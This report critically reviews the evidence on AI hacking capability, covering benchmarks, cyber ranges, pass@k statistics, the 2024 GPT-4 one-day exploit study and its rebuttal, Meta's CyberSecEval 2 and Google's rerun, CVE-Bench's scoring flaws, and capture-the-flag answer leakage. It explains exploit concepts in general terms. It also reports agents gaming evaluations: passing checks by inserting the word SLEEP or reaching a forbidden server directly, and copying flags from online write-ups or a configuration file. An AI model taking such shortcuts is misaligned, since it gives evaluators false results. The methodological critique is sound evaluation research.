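# How reliable is the published evidence on AI cyber capabilities?

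## What is claimed about AI hacking, and how it is measured

AI cyber capability is the ability of an AI system to hack, which includes finding flaws in software, exploiting them, and moving through computer networks without the owner's permission. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text and code. Developers connect them to tools so that they can run commands and react to the results. Defenders want the same abilities so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Governments, forecasters and AI companies rely on measurements of cyber capability to decide whether to release a model or how quickly to patch software, and to estimate how likely a serious attack is.

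A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is input or code that uses a vulnerability to do something the owner did not permit. Suppose a program reserves memory for a 64-character name but never checks the length of the name a visitor types. The missing check is the vulnerability. The exploit is a 200-character "name" written so that the extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory and make the program run the visitor's commands. Publicly known vulnerabilities usually get an entry in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). A one-day is a vulnerability that has been published but not patched everywhere. A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's maintainers do not yet know about.

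### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI can hack may mean any of four things:

- Vulnerability discovery: the model finds a flaw in a piece of software.
- Exploit development: the model writes working code that uses a flaw.
- Network attack: the model gets from machine to machine, step after step, until it reaches its target.
- Uplift: people who attack with AI do better than comparable people without it, or more people become able to attack at all.

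Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next. A model may spot the missing length check but fail to write a "name" that does more than crash the program. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on one Anthropic model, concludes that the model is a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advance in finding flaws is unclear.

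Official labels can also obscure which capability is being claimed. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. The rating may therefore be based on discovery and exploit development or on network attack, and neither criterion involves measuring uplift.

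*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes two forms of uplift. AI may raise people's skill, so that more of them can launch sophisticated attacks, or it may raise throughput, so that attacks come faster and in greater number.

### Capability in late 2026

The strongest models of late 2026 can find vulnerabilities, write exploits and carry an attack through a network with no human help. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), these two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. Nobody had planted a route for them to find. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models are able to do, not what the public could get the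 products to do. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 each. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Tests on real products provide similar evidence. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes tests it ran with OpenAI using 226 challenges against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days, including one in a widely deployed database system. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest tier.

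Older negative results may not apply to current models. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges. It solved 12, none of them hard, and they concluded that it could not carry out an attack from end to end. That conclusion was fair for that one model, but it is now out of date. A badly run test leaves a model's ability unknown, so flaws in a study are not evidence that the model is weak.

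### Kinds of evidence

Most published figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a standard scoring method. A common task is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, borrowed from contests among human hackers. The designer hides a string of characters, called the flag, behind a security puzzle, and whoever recovers the string has solved the challenge. In a simple challenge, the flag might be inside the administrator's account on a web shop with a faulty login form.

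Other benchmarks use old vulnerabilities in real programs. CyberGym has 1,507 of them. The model receives a description of the flaw and must write code that makes the program crash. A good score is evidence of exploit development but little evidence of discovery, because the description already identifies the flaw. Most of the roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI gathered in June 2026 measured exploit writing. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the achievable maximum that it no longer separates models.

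A cyber range is a simulated network where a model or a person can safely attempt a multi-step attack. The AI Security Institute has built ranges as chains of machines, services and vulnerabilities that begin at the point of initial access. It acknowledges that they had no active defenders, defensive tooling or penalty for setting off an alert.

In an expert demonstration, specialists have a model search real software for vulnerabilities and check what it finds. A confirmed zero-day in a popular database is about the strongest evidence there is that a model can discover vulnerabilities. But outsiders seldom learn how many attempts failed first or how much the specialists guided the model.

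Measuring uplift requires a trial in which experimenters assign some participants to work with AI and comparable participants to work without it, then compare the two groups, as the research institute RAND has done. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks as the model, under stated conditions. It allows a comparison between people and the model, but does not measure what people could achieve using the model.

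Incident reports come from companies and agencies that investigate real attacks. They are the best evidence that attackers actually use AI, but they have no comparison group, so readers can't tell how well the same attackers would have done without it.

| Evidence | Discovery | Exploit development | Network attack | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Only if the task withholds the flaw | Yes | Rarely | No |
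| Cyber range | In part, if nobody planted a route | In part | Yes | No |
| Expert demonstration | Yes | Yes | Only if the target is a network | No |
| Human trial | No | No | No | Yes, for the people and tasks in the trial |
| Incident report | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if logs show what the model did | Shows use, not the size of the effect |

### The settings behind a score

A language model on its own only produces text. If asked to scan a network, it can write the command but can't run it. A scaffold is the software around the model that runs the command, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step. It may also keep notes and restart failed attempts. A model can appear less capable than it is if its scaffold is weak.

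The token budget has a similar effect. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and the budget caps how many a model may use in one attempt. If mapping a network takes two million tokens, a model will fail with a budget of one million but may pass with three million. The AI Security Institute has run its ranges with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Prompts, tools and budget together make up elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. A failure after poor elicitation is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task. The institute acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

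Then there is the number of tries. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. Take a model that solves a task in 20% of independent attempts. It fails 80% of the time, and the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times:

pass@10 = 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.11 = 0.89

Testers report pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts, at different values of k. In Epoch AI's inventory, the AI Security Institute's CTF scores are pass@1, Anthropic's benchmark of smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) uses pass@8, OpenAI's CTF scores use pass@12, and OpenAI's cyber range scores use pass@16. With no change in its ability, a model with a 20% chance of solving each task on each attempt would score 20% at pass@1, 83% at pass@8, 93% at pass@12 and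 97% at pass@16.

The arithmetic assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. A model that always solves two tasks out of ten and never solves the other eight also averages 20%, but it still scores 20% at pass@10. Real results tend to fall between these two cases. On a set of ten long attack scenarios, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and at least once on nine of the ten. The nine out of ten is more informative about an attacker who can retry cheaply and unnoticed, while the 59% is more informative when a failed attempt would alert a security team.

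### Reliability and validity

A result is reliable if repeating the test would give the same result. It is valid if the test measures what people claim it measures. A result can be reliable without being valid. For example, if a model's training data included a benchmark's answers (a fault known as contamination), the model may get the same high score every time, but the score will not be a valid measure of its hacking skill.

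The most obvious threat to reliability is the small number of runs. The AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a range called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is then 7% to 65%. The interval is much narrower for the 12 out of 12 score on Zero Energy, with a lower limit of about 73%. Repeating a test also requires the same checkpoint, meaning the same saved version of the model from its training. The Cooling Tower result came from a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview than the one in the institute's previous reports, though the product name stayed the same.

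A single benchmark can understate models' abilities in one way and overstate them in another. ExploitGym tests whether models can use 898 real vulnerabilities to run code of their choosing. Its creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of those vulnerabilities allow this, so a raw score of 50% could be three-quarters of the achievable maximum. But the benchmark also switches off standard security protections, which makes the tasks easier than on an ordinary machine.

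How valid a test is depends partly on the claim it is used to support. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network in the Zero Energy test, and that a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended. The result is good evidence that the models can move through a hardened network from a foothold inside it. It is much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside, and no evidence that they can stay hidden. The institute still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models may be capable of more than the range required.

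### Why capability is not risk

Even if a test is reliable and valid, its score does not measure danger, according to *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025). Lukošiūtė and Swanda, then at Cisco Systems, start from the three questions of ordinary risk assessment: what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how bad it would be. A benchmark designer answers the first question by choosing a task. The score partly answers the second, because attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works.

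The rest depends on whether AI cuts attackers' costs, lets them hit many targets at once, removes their need for expertise, or helps them get past existing defences. How much harm follows depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people it enables to carry out attacks.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Models write fluent scam emails for almost nothing, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An industry group's count dropped suddenly that year, which the group attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably never what limited phishing. They also suspect that researchers measured the wrong skill, since some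 scammers make their messages implausible on purpose so that only the most credulous people reply.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda then asked OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 100 technical questions of the sort an intruder might ask. The models answered at least 90% of them, and between 33% and 55% of the answers were correct. They nonetheless rated the risk as moderate, because the models' help sped up people who already knew how to hack but did not enable a novice to carry out a whole attack.

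Lukošiūtė and Swanda themselves raise the best objection to their framework, which is that nobody can reliably foresee which abilities attackers will take up, so broad testing has value as an early warning. They accept that the framework is incomplete but answer that researchers with limited time must still choose what to study. That is reasonable, but the framework is still only as good as its latest inputs. The "moderate" rating applied to chat assistants of that generation, and they warned that openly available tools for automating parts of an attack would raise the risk considerably.

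Attackers are now using such tools. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that at the start of November 2026 officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a surge in discovered vulnerabilities but no matching rise in exploitation yet. Three weeks later the centre announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers who combine ready-made hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access. They exploited no new weaknesses, but they gained speed, scale and persistence at lower cost. A benchmark of zero-day discovery would have been a poor guide to those gains.

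## Two conflicting results from 2024: GPT-4 agents and Meta's CyberSecEval 2

In April 2024, two research groups reached opposite conclusions about whether language models could exploit software vulnerabilities. Researchers at the University of Illinois reported that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the published vulnerabilities they gave it. A week later, researchers at Meta reported that GPT-4 and other models did badly on their exploitation tests and were unlikely to disrupt either attack or defence. Both groups tested models that are now several generations old, so neither result shows what AI can do in late 2026. The studies are still useful because critics worked out in detail why the Illinois result may have been too high and why Meta's was too low.

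### GPT-4 and fifteen published vulnerabilities

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 one-day vulnerabilities in open-source software. Fourteen came from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper. Most were in web software. They included SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a form and the website runs them, and cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers. Eight of the 15 were rated high or critical in severity. The researchers left out any vulnerability they could not reproduce in a sandbox, for example because the CVE description was too vague or the old software no longer ran.

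Their scaffold was 91 lines of code and gave GPT-4 a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, web search and the CVE description of the vulnerability. The researchers judged by hand whether each exploit had worked.

GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities, while GPT-3.5 and eight open models exploited none. Two free security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, also exploited none, though the researchers were unable to run them on some of the vulnerabilities. Without the CVE description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one, or 7% of the 15.

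The 87% counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded (pass@5). Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time on average, so quoting the 87% without mentioning the five attempts makes a single run look more than twice as successful as it was. The two figures are consistent, since a model with a 40% chance on every task would be expected to score 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% at pass@5.

The sample is also small. The exact 95% confidence interval for 13 successes out of 15 runs from the success rate that would produce 13 or more successes only 2.5% of the time to the rate that would produce 13 or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

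P(13 or more of 15) ≈ 0.025 at a true rate of 60%

P(13 or fewer of 15) ≈ 0.025 at a true rate of 98%

The interval is therefore 60% to 98%, and for one success out of 15 it is 0.2% to 32%. These don't overlap, so the CVE description clearly made a difference to this agent. But both calculations treat the 15 vulnerabilities as a random sample of one-days, which they were not.

Fang and colleagues also put the cost of a successful exploit at $8.80, compared with $25 for a human expert. They based the human figure on an assumed 30 minutes' work at $50 an hour, without timing an expert on these tasks.

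### Did GPT-4 write the exploits or look them up?

Ten days after the preprint appeared, the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a rebuttal, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). He had found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities. Most were a few lines long, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database linked to them. The agent could search the web, so it may have found these exploits and adapted them instead of working out its own.

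Fang and colleagues stressed that 11 of their 15 vulnerabilities became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that GPT-4 exploited nine of those. This is good evidence that GPT-4 didn't remember the exploits from its training data, but it doesn't rule out that the agent looked them up.

Rohlf also objected to the task selection, since thousands of CVEs appear every year and the ones that researchers can easily reproduce are likely to be simple and well documented. Another objection was that nobody outside the group could check the result, because the group had released no prompts, code or model outputs. Rohlf also ran an informal trial, giving GPT-4 the description of one vulnerability without web search. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained, but a single trial on one flaw adds little evidence.

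Both explanations predict the fall from 87% to 7%, because removing the description took away the agent's hint about the flaw and also the information it would have needed to search for an existing exploit. Testing the agent with the description but without web search could separate the two explanations, but the preprint does not report such a test. In the study's favour, GPT-3.5 and the open models ran in the same agent and exploited nothing, so turning search results into a working attack can't have been trivial. Real attackers can also search the web. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a GPT-4 agent could attack unpatched software with the help of public material, but weak evidence that it could write an exploit from a description alone.

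Rohlf overreached too. The critique showed that evidence for the claimed ability was missing, but its title says that agents "can not" do it. It also asserted, without measurements, that AI helped defenders far more than attackers. Rohlf had some connection to Meta's work, since Meta's researchers thanked Rohlf for feedback and guidance in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), published four months after the critique. However, anyone can look up the listed public exploits, so that evidence doesn't depend on Rohlf's neutrality.

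In the preprint's ethics statement, Fang's group said it had shown its findings to OpenAI, which explicitly asked it not to publish the prompts. The group offered them on request instead. Rohlf replied that publication would have put nobody at risk and that defenders should assume attackers already have similar tools. OpenAI's request, as the group described it, covered only the prompts, so it does not explain why the group also withheld the logs of what the agent searched for, which would have done much to settle the main dispute.

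As of a 2025 review, the preprint's latest version was four days older than the critique, so it contained no reply. The group nearly conceded one point in its next paper. In the abstract, which Schneier reproduced in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, the researchers wrote that agents "still perform poorly" on vulnerabilities unknown to them in advance. They proposed teams of agents as a remedy.

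Despite these arguments, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the 87% figure as an established result, and its summary of the study mentions neither the five attempts nor the web search.

### How Google raised the scores on Meta's tests

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) instead tested models on randomly generated programs, each about 100 lines long and containing a flaw. The model had to supply an input that exploited the flaw, and no exploits for these programs existed online. Most models failed to solve the tests completely, although models that were better at coding scored higher. The researchers concluded that more research was needed before models could write exploits on their own. They released their code and tests.

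Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) used that release to run the tests again. They worked at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, and they had built a scaffold called Naptime. They reported scores up to 20 times higher than Meta's. They had changed five things:

1. Reasoning: Meta's prompt contained the whole program and demanded a single answer in a fixed format, with no working. Naptime let the model reason in writing first.
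2. Feedback: Meta's models answered once and never saw what their input did. With Naptime, a model could take up to 16 steps, run the program and correct its mistakes.
3. Tools: Naptime supplied a code browser, a Python interpreter for calculations, and a debugger, which pauses a program so that the user can inspect its memory.
4. Crash detection: corrupted memory does not always make a program crash, so a successful input can look like a failure. Google added AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops the program when it misuses memory.
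5. Attempts: Google allowed 10 or 20 independent attempts, and software checked each one automatically.

For example, one of the test programs takes a four-byte number, then a four-byte message length, then the message itself. A message that is too long spills into neighbouring memory. Under Meta's prompt, GPT-4 answered with four Bs followed by a row of As. The program would read the first four As as a message length of more than a billion characters and reject the input. GPT-4 had the right general idea, since the attack needed a long string. A single test run would have exposed the formatting mistake, but Meta's set-up didn't allow one.

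These are the scores for GPT-4 Turbo, where 1.00 is the maximum. Both memory corruption rows include the crash detector throughout.

| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory corruption, corrected | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

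The "20 times" figure compares Naptime's 1.00 with the 0.05 in Meta's paper, so it combines the effect of better tools with the effect of extra attempts. The buffer overflow score rose from 0.02 to 0.71 with one attempt each, and from 0.20 to 1.00, a factor of five, with 20 attempts each. Even the factor of five understates the change, because the tests gave partial credit and every success Google saw with Meta's prompt on the buffer overflow tests was partial.

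The gains on advanced memory corruption had a different cause. The crash detector alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score, from 0.16 to 0.32. Naptime's tools added only another 0.04 on a single attempt, but they added more when the model got more attempts.

Glazunov and Brand also found a fault that made Meta's tests too easy. Many of the generated programs crashed as soon as they received an unexpected character, so a model could pass without finding the intended flaw. When Google removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55 (last row of the table). The fault therefore made Meta's benchmark overstate what models could do, while its poor elicitation had the opposite effect.

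With 20 attempts on the buffer overflow tests, better tools made little difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.19 with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime, then 0.72 after Google added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability, so Naptime's scores can also understate what a model can do.

Because Google kept the models the same, it could attribute the gains to the set-up. Researchers often can't do this. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared an old and a new version of PentestGPT, a scaffold for security testing. The new version, running Claude Opus 4.8, broke into all three target machines, while the old one, running the open model Kimi K2.5, never finished two of them. The researchers said they could not explain the improvement, because the model, the scaffold and the degree of human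 involvement had all changed.

Despite their result, Glazunov and Brand thought models needed substantial progress before they would make much difference to a security researcher's daily work. But their team soon had a result on real software. According to Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, the successor system used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find an unreported vulnerability in SQLite, a database program, in time for its developers to fix it before release. Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 0.01 on the buffer overflow tests with Meta's prompt.

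### Opposite errors in the two studies

The Illinois agent had tools, web search, a description of the flaw and five attempts, but the answers to its tasks were online. Meta's tasks had no answers online and a computer scored them, but its models had no tools and only one attempt. Naptime came close to combining the strengths of both studies, and GPT-4 Turbo did well on it.

The headline results also conflict less than they seem to. The 87% is GPT-4's success rate at exploiting flaws that had been described to it. The models tested in CyberSecEval 2 had to find the flaw in the program before they could exploit it. The closest figure in the Illinois study is the 7% that GPT-4 scored without a description. Averaging the 87% with the CyberSecEval 2 scores would be meaningless because the two studies measured different abilities.

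Researchers know much more about the error in Meta's result than about the possible error in the Illinois one. Meta released enough for Google to run the same tests on the same model, and within two months Google showed that Meta's scores were too low and its conclusion was wrong. The Illinois group didn't release enough for outsiders to check its 87% figure the same way, so that figure may be badly inflated or roughly right.

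### CVE-Bench and its scoring errors

Three members of the Illinois group later helped build a larger and more open test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025). The team started from the CVEs published between 1 May and 14 June 2024 and kept 40 critical vulnerabilities in free web software, again dropping any they could not reproduce. They spent between 5 and 24 hours on each one building a working exploit to prove that the task was solvable. Software checked whether the agent had achieved any of eight outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator or reading a secret database table. The team released the data and code.

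With five attempts per task, the best agents running GPT-4o exploited 13% of the vulnerabilities without a description and 25% with one. The paper's introduction attributes the 13% to the test with descriptions, which contradicts its results section. The drop from 87% to 25% makes the 87% look implausible as a success rate for web vulnerabilities in general, but the drop can't be attributed to task selection alone because the model and scaffolds had also changed.

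The scaffold also had a large effect here. The paper's introduction gives 2.5% for an agent designed for capture-the-flag challenges and 13% for a team of specialised agents with sqlmap, a standard tool that automates SQL injection.

A run could count as a success even if the agent did not exploit the flaw described to it. In one task, an agent ignored the SQL injection it had been told about and used an easier one in the login form. A real attacker would do the same, but counting this as a success makes the score a weaker measure of whether models can turn a given description into an exploit.

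The scoring itself then turned out to be faulty. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, wrote a checklist for tests of AI agents and tried it on CVE-Bench. Some of them had built CVE-Bench, so they were correcting their own work. They found two errors:

- In one kind of SQL injection, the attacker tells the database to pause and learns from the delay whether a guess was right. The scoring software looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log and did not check that the database had actually paused. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query. This inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points.
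- In another attack, the agent has to trick the website into contacting a forbidden server. The agent could reach that server directly, and the scoring software counted this as a success. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers blocked the shortcut.

The first error exceeds 25%, the best score in the original paper, so it can't have inflated those results by the full amount. The researchers noticed the second error when agents repeatedly passed the same check in trial runs. Among ten other popular agent benchmarks, Zhu, Jin and colleagues found seven with faulty tasks and seven with faulty scoring.

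Scores on CVE-Bench have since risen substantially. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports a score of 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0, which predates the corrections. If both scoring errors inflated that result by the amounts above, the corrected score would be about 48%, still nearly twice the best score from 2025. This is only a rough check, since a newer model might use the shortcuts more or less often than the older agents did.

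*CyberEvolver* reports a best result without a description of 37.5% on the corrected version 2.1.0, from the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. The gap between 90% and 37.5% doesn't measure how far open models lag behind, because the models, scaffolds and benchmark versions all differed.

The same experiments confirm that elicitation still matters. With Kimi K2.5 on the same tasks, one method that lets an agent rewrite its own scaffold solved 25%, even after 640 evaluations. The CyberEvolver method, which diagnoses each failure before changing the scaffold, solved 37.5% with at most 16 scaffold versions per target.

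Newer tests also come closer to answering Rohlf's question. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to Claude Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from eight of them on its own. Anthropic ran this test itself, but the test starts from a patch, so the model has to work out what flaw the patch fixed and how to exploit it. Rohlf's criticisms of the 2024 study remain sound, but the accompanying claim that models could not exploit complex vulnerabilities is out of date.

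### Thin reporting and what publication guarantees

The Illinois preprint was fairly typical of its field. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, reviewed 19 papers that described 18 AI hacking prototypes. They listed a publication venue for only four of the papers, and two of those venues were workshops. Researchers typically ran each test five times. The papers described three of the testbeds in so little detail that other researchers would struggle to rebuild them. Only one prototype, from Happe's own earlier work, had a human baseline.

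By these standards, the Illinois study was better than many. It named its vulnerabilities, ran each test five times, reported costs and compared the agent with existing tools. But Happe and Cito give a reason to doubt the tool comparison. ZAP's baseline scan stops after one minute by default, which is too short to cover most websites, and the preprint does not state which settings the researchers used.

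A more recent survey suggests that formal publication has become more common. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, found that about 42% of 81 papers were preprints. Another 17% had appeared at leading AI conferences and 14% at leading security conferences, some in workshop or poster sessions.

Each kind of publication guarantees something different:

- Preprint: the authors have posted the paper online without peer review. Moderators may check that it is on topic, but nobody has to check the results.
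- Workshop paper: a few researchers have usually given it a short review. Many workshops welcome unfinished work.
- Conference paper: in computer science, leading conferences do much of what journals do in other fields. Several reviewers read the full paper, and the conference rejects most submissions.
- Journal article: reviewers can also demand several rounds of revision, which takes longer. In a field that moves this fast, the models are often out of date by the time the article appears.

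Peer review catches some mistakes. Fang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could find 55.6% of the 11 vulnerabilities published after its training data ended. No whole number out of 11 gives that percentage, so a careful reviewer might have asked about it. But reviewers at any kind of venue rarely rerun experiments. Some security conferences have a separate committee that tests a paper's code and data, usually only if the authors volunteer.

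A paper's venue is therefore a weak guide to whether its numbers are right. CVE-Bench appeared at ICML, a leading AI conference, but its creators later rechecked it and found scoring errors. Preprints can also find a venue later. Happe and Cito's review listed Cybench and AutoPenBench among the papers without a venue, and both later appeared at major conferences. Google published its correction of Meta's scores in a blog post, and the correction was convincing because Meta had released the tests and Google reproduced the original scores before changing anything.

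## Capture-the-flag benchmarks whose answers are public

Releasing a test, as Meta did, lets outsiders check it but usually makes its answers public too. The problem is worst for benchmarks made from past capture-the-flag contests, because players and organisers post write-ups afterwards that explain how to solve the challenges and often include the flags. A model may have been trained on a write-up or may find it online during the test, and either way it can submit the correct flag without solving the challenge.

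### How Cybench and NYU CTF Bench work

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) collects 40 challenges from four professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024. For each one, the agent gets a short description, some files and a Linux command line. In a challenge called MOTP, for example, the target is a website that asks for a username, a password and one-time codes. The files include the site's source code, which reveals the username and password and contains a bug that lets a visitor skip the one-time codes. The agent's copy of the site has a dummy flag, so the agent must attack the running site to get the real one. A program awards 1 if the submitted string matches the real flag and 0 otherwise.

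The best model tested on Cybench in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the challenges with one attempt at each. Zhang and colleagues chose recent contests to limit contamination, and nearly half the challenges were released after the training cutoffs of most of the tested models. That protection disappears as companies train newer models. The Cybench paper also prints the real flag, which is the answer, for the MOTP challenge.

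In *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) took 200 challenges from the 2017–2023 editions of CSAW, a contest run by New York University. They checked by hand that each challenge still worked and counted it as solved if a model succeeded in any of five attempts. The public dataset stores each flag in the same file as the challenge description, but the testing software hides the flag from the model.

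Both benchmarks spread quickly because they are free, need no human judge and come with results from human contestants. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already had their own CTF tests but had not released them. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic later used public CTF benchmarks in the reports they publish with new models.

### Remembering an answer and looking it up

A model may have seen the answers in its training data, which is called contamination, or it may look them up during the test. Cutting off the internet prevents most lookups but does not address contamination. The answers to recent challenges were published too late to be in the training data, but an agent may still find them online. The same was true of most of the vulnerabilities in the Illinois study.

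NYU CTF Bench produced an early hint of contamination. Claude 3 scored 1,500 points on the 2022 CSAW final, above the human median of 1,321, but scored nothing on the 2023 contest, which took place after its training data ended. This evidence is weak because a single challenge can be worth 500 points, so Claude 3 may have solved as few as three. GPT-4 also showed the opposite pattern, with no points in 2022 and 300 in the 2023 qualifying round.

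Outsiders can rarely prove contamination, because companies don't publish their training data. *Excess Separability* (2026) reviews methods that try to detect it from a model's behaviour or internal activity. One method scored 54 and 52, on a scale where 50 is guessing, for test items that had appeared once or twice in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found plain evidence in some models, which write out complete questions and answers from general benchmarks that they weren't shown during the test. It proposes recalculating scores with every leaked item marked wrong.

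Looking up an answer is easier to catch because the agent's commands appear in the log, also called a trace or transcript. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a search of old test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Copied answers accounted for at least 0.3% of the Cybench runs. CAISI traced four solves, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3, to online write-ups. It also learned that agents had found a flag left by accident in a task's configuration file.

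### Old challenges against live contests

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) avoided both problems by entering agents in contests that were still running, before anyone had published solutions. They used five online contests from July and August 2025 and ran the same agents on NYU CTF Bench for comparison. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each pairing of model and scaffold had three attempts per challenge, with a budget of about $3 per attempt.

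The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones, and all six combinations did better on the old challenges. The old benchmark raised the scores in this case, but the three models ranked in the same order on both sets.

Contamination could explain the gap, since the old challenges all predate the end of the models' training data and the live ones all came later. But the live contests may also have been harder. CTFtime, a website that tracks these contests, gives each one a weight based partly on participation and votes, which players use as a rough guide to difficulty. The live contests averaged 39.6, compared with 31.6 for the old ones. Two of the five live contests, UIUCTF and SekaiCTF, account for the difference. The other three had weights of about 25, so comparing only those with the old challenges would be a fairer test of contamination. Lee and colleagues call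 the overall difficulty broadly comparable and acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations.

The evidence that agents look up answers is more direct. With web search added, D-CIPHER's score on the old benchmark rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 cases of copying. In 63 the agent took the flag itself from an outside source, and in 8 it followed a published solution. In one case the agent got the flag from software that the benchmark's creators had published.

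These percentages correspond to 68 solves out of 540 without web search and 130 with it, a gain of 62. If each of the 71 cases was a separate solve, only 59 solves without copying remain, fewer than the original 68, so the whole gain may have come from copying. However, the prompt encouraged this by requiring the agent to start with a web search and giving an example plan that suggested researching "techniques and solutions". The figures show how easily an agent can find the answers, but they are weak evidence of how often it would look for them unprompted.

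Lee and colleagues also tried to measure contamination by telling D-CIPHER, run without the web search tool, "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". The combined score of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. They attribute the drop largely to models no longer recalling known solutions.

That inference is weak. Everything a model knows about security is pre-trained knowledge, so the instruction may have suppressed legitimate skill, which Lee and colleagues meant to allow. The difference is also small, at 49 solves out of 360 against 35 out of 360. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten.

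Lee and colleagues also found faults that lower scores. Of the 210 challenges in the version of NYU CTF Bench they used, 26 had problems such as missing files or links to machines that no longer existed. There were at least ten they could not repair. They excluded all 26 from their comparison, much as Epoch AI corrects for flawed tasks in newer benchmarks.

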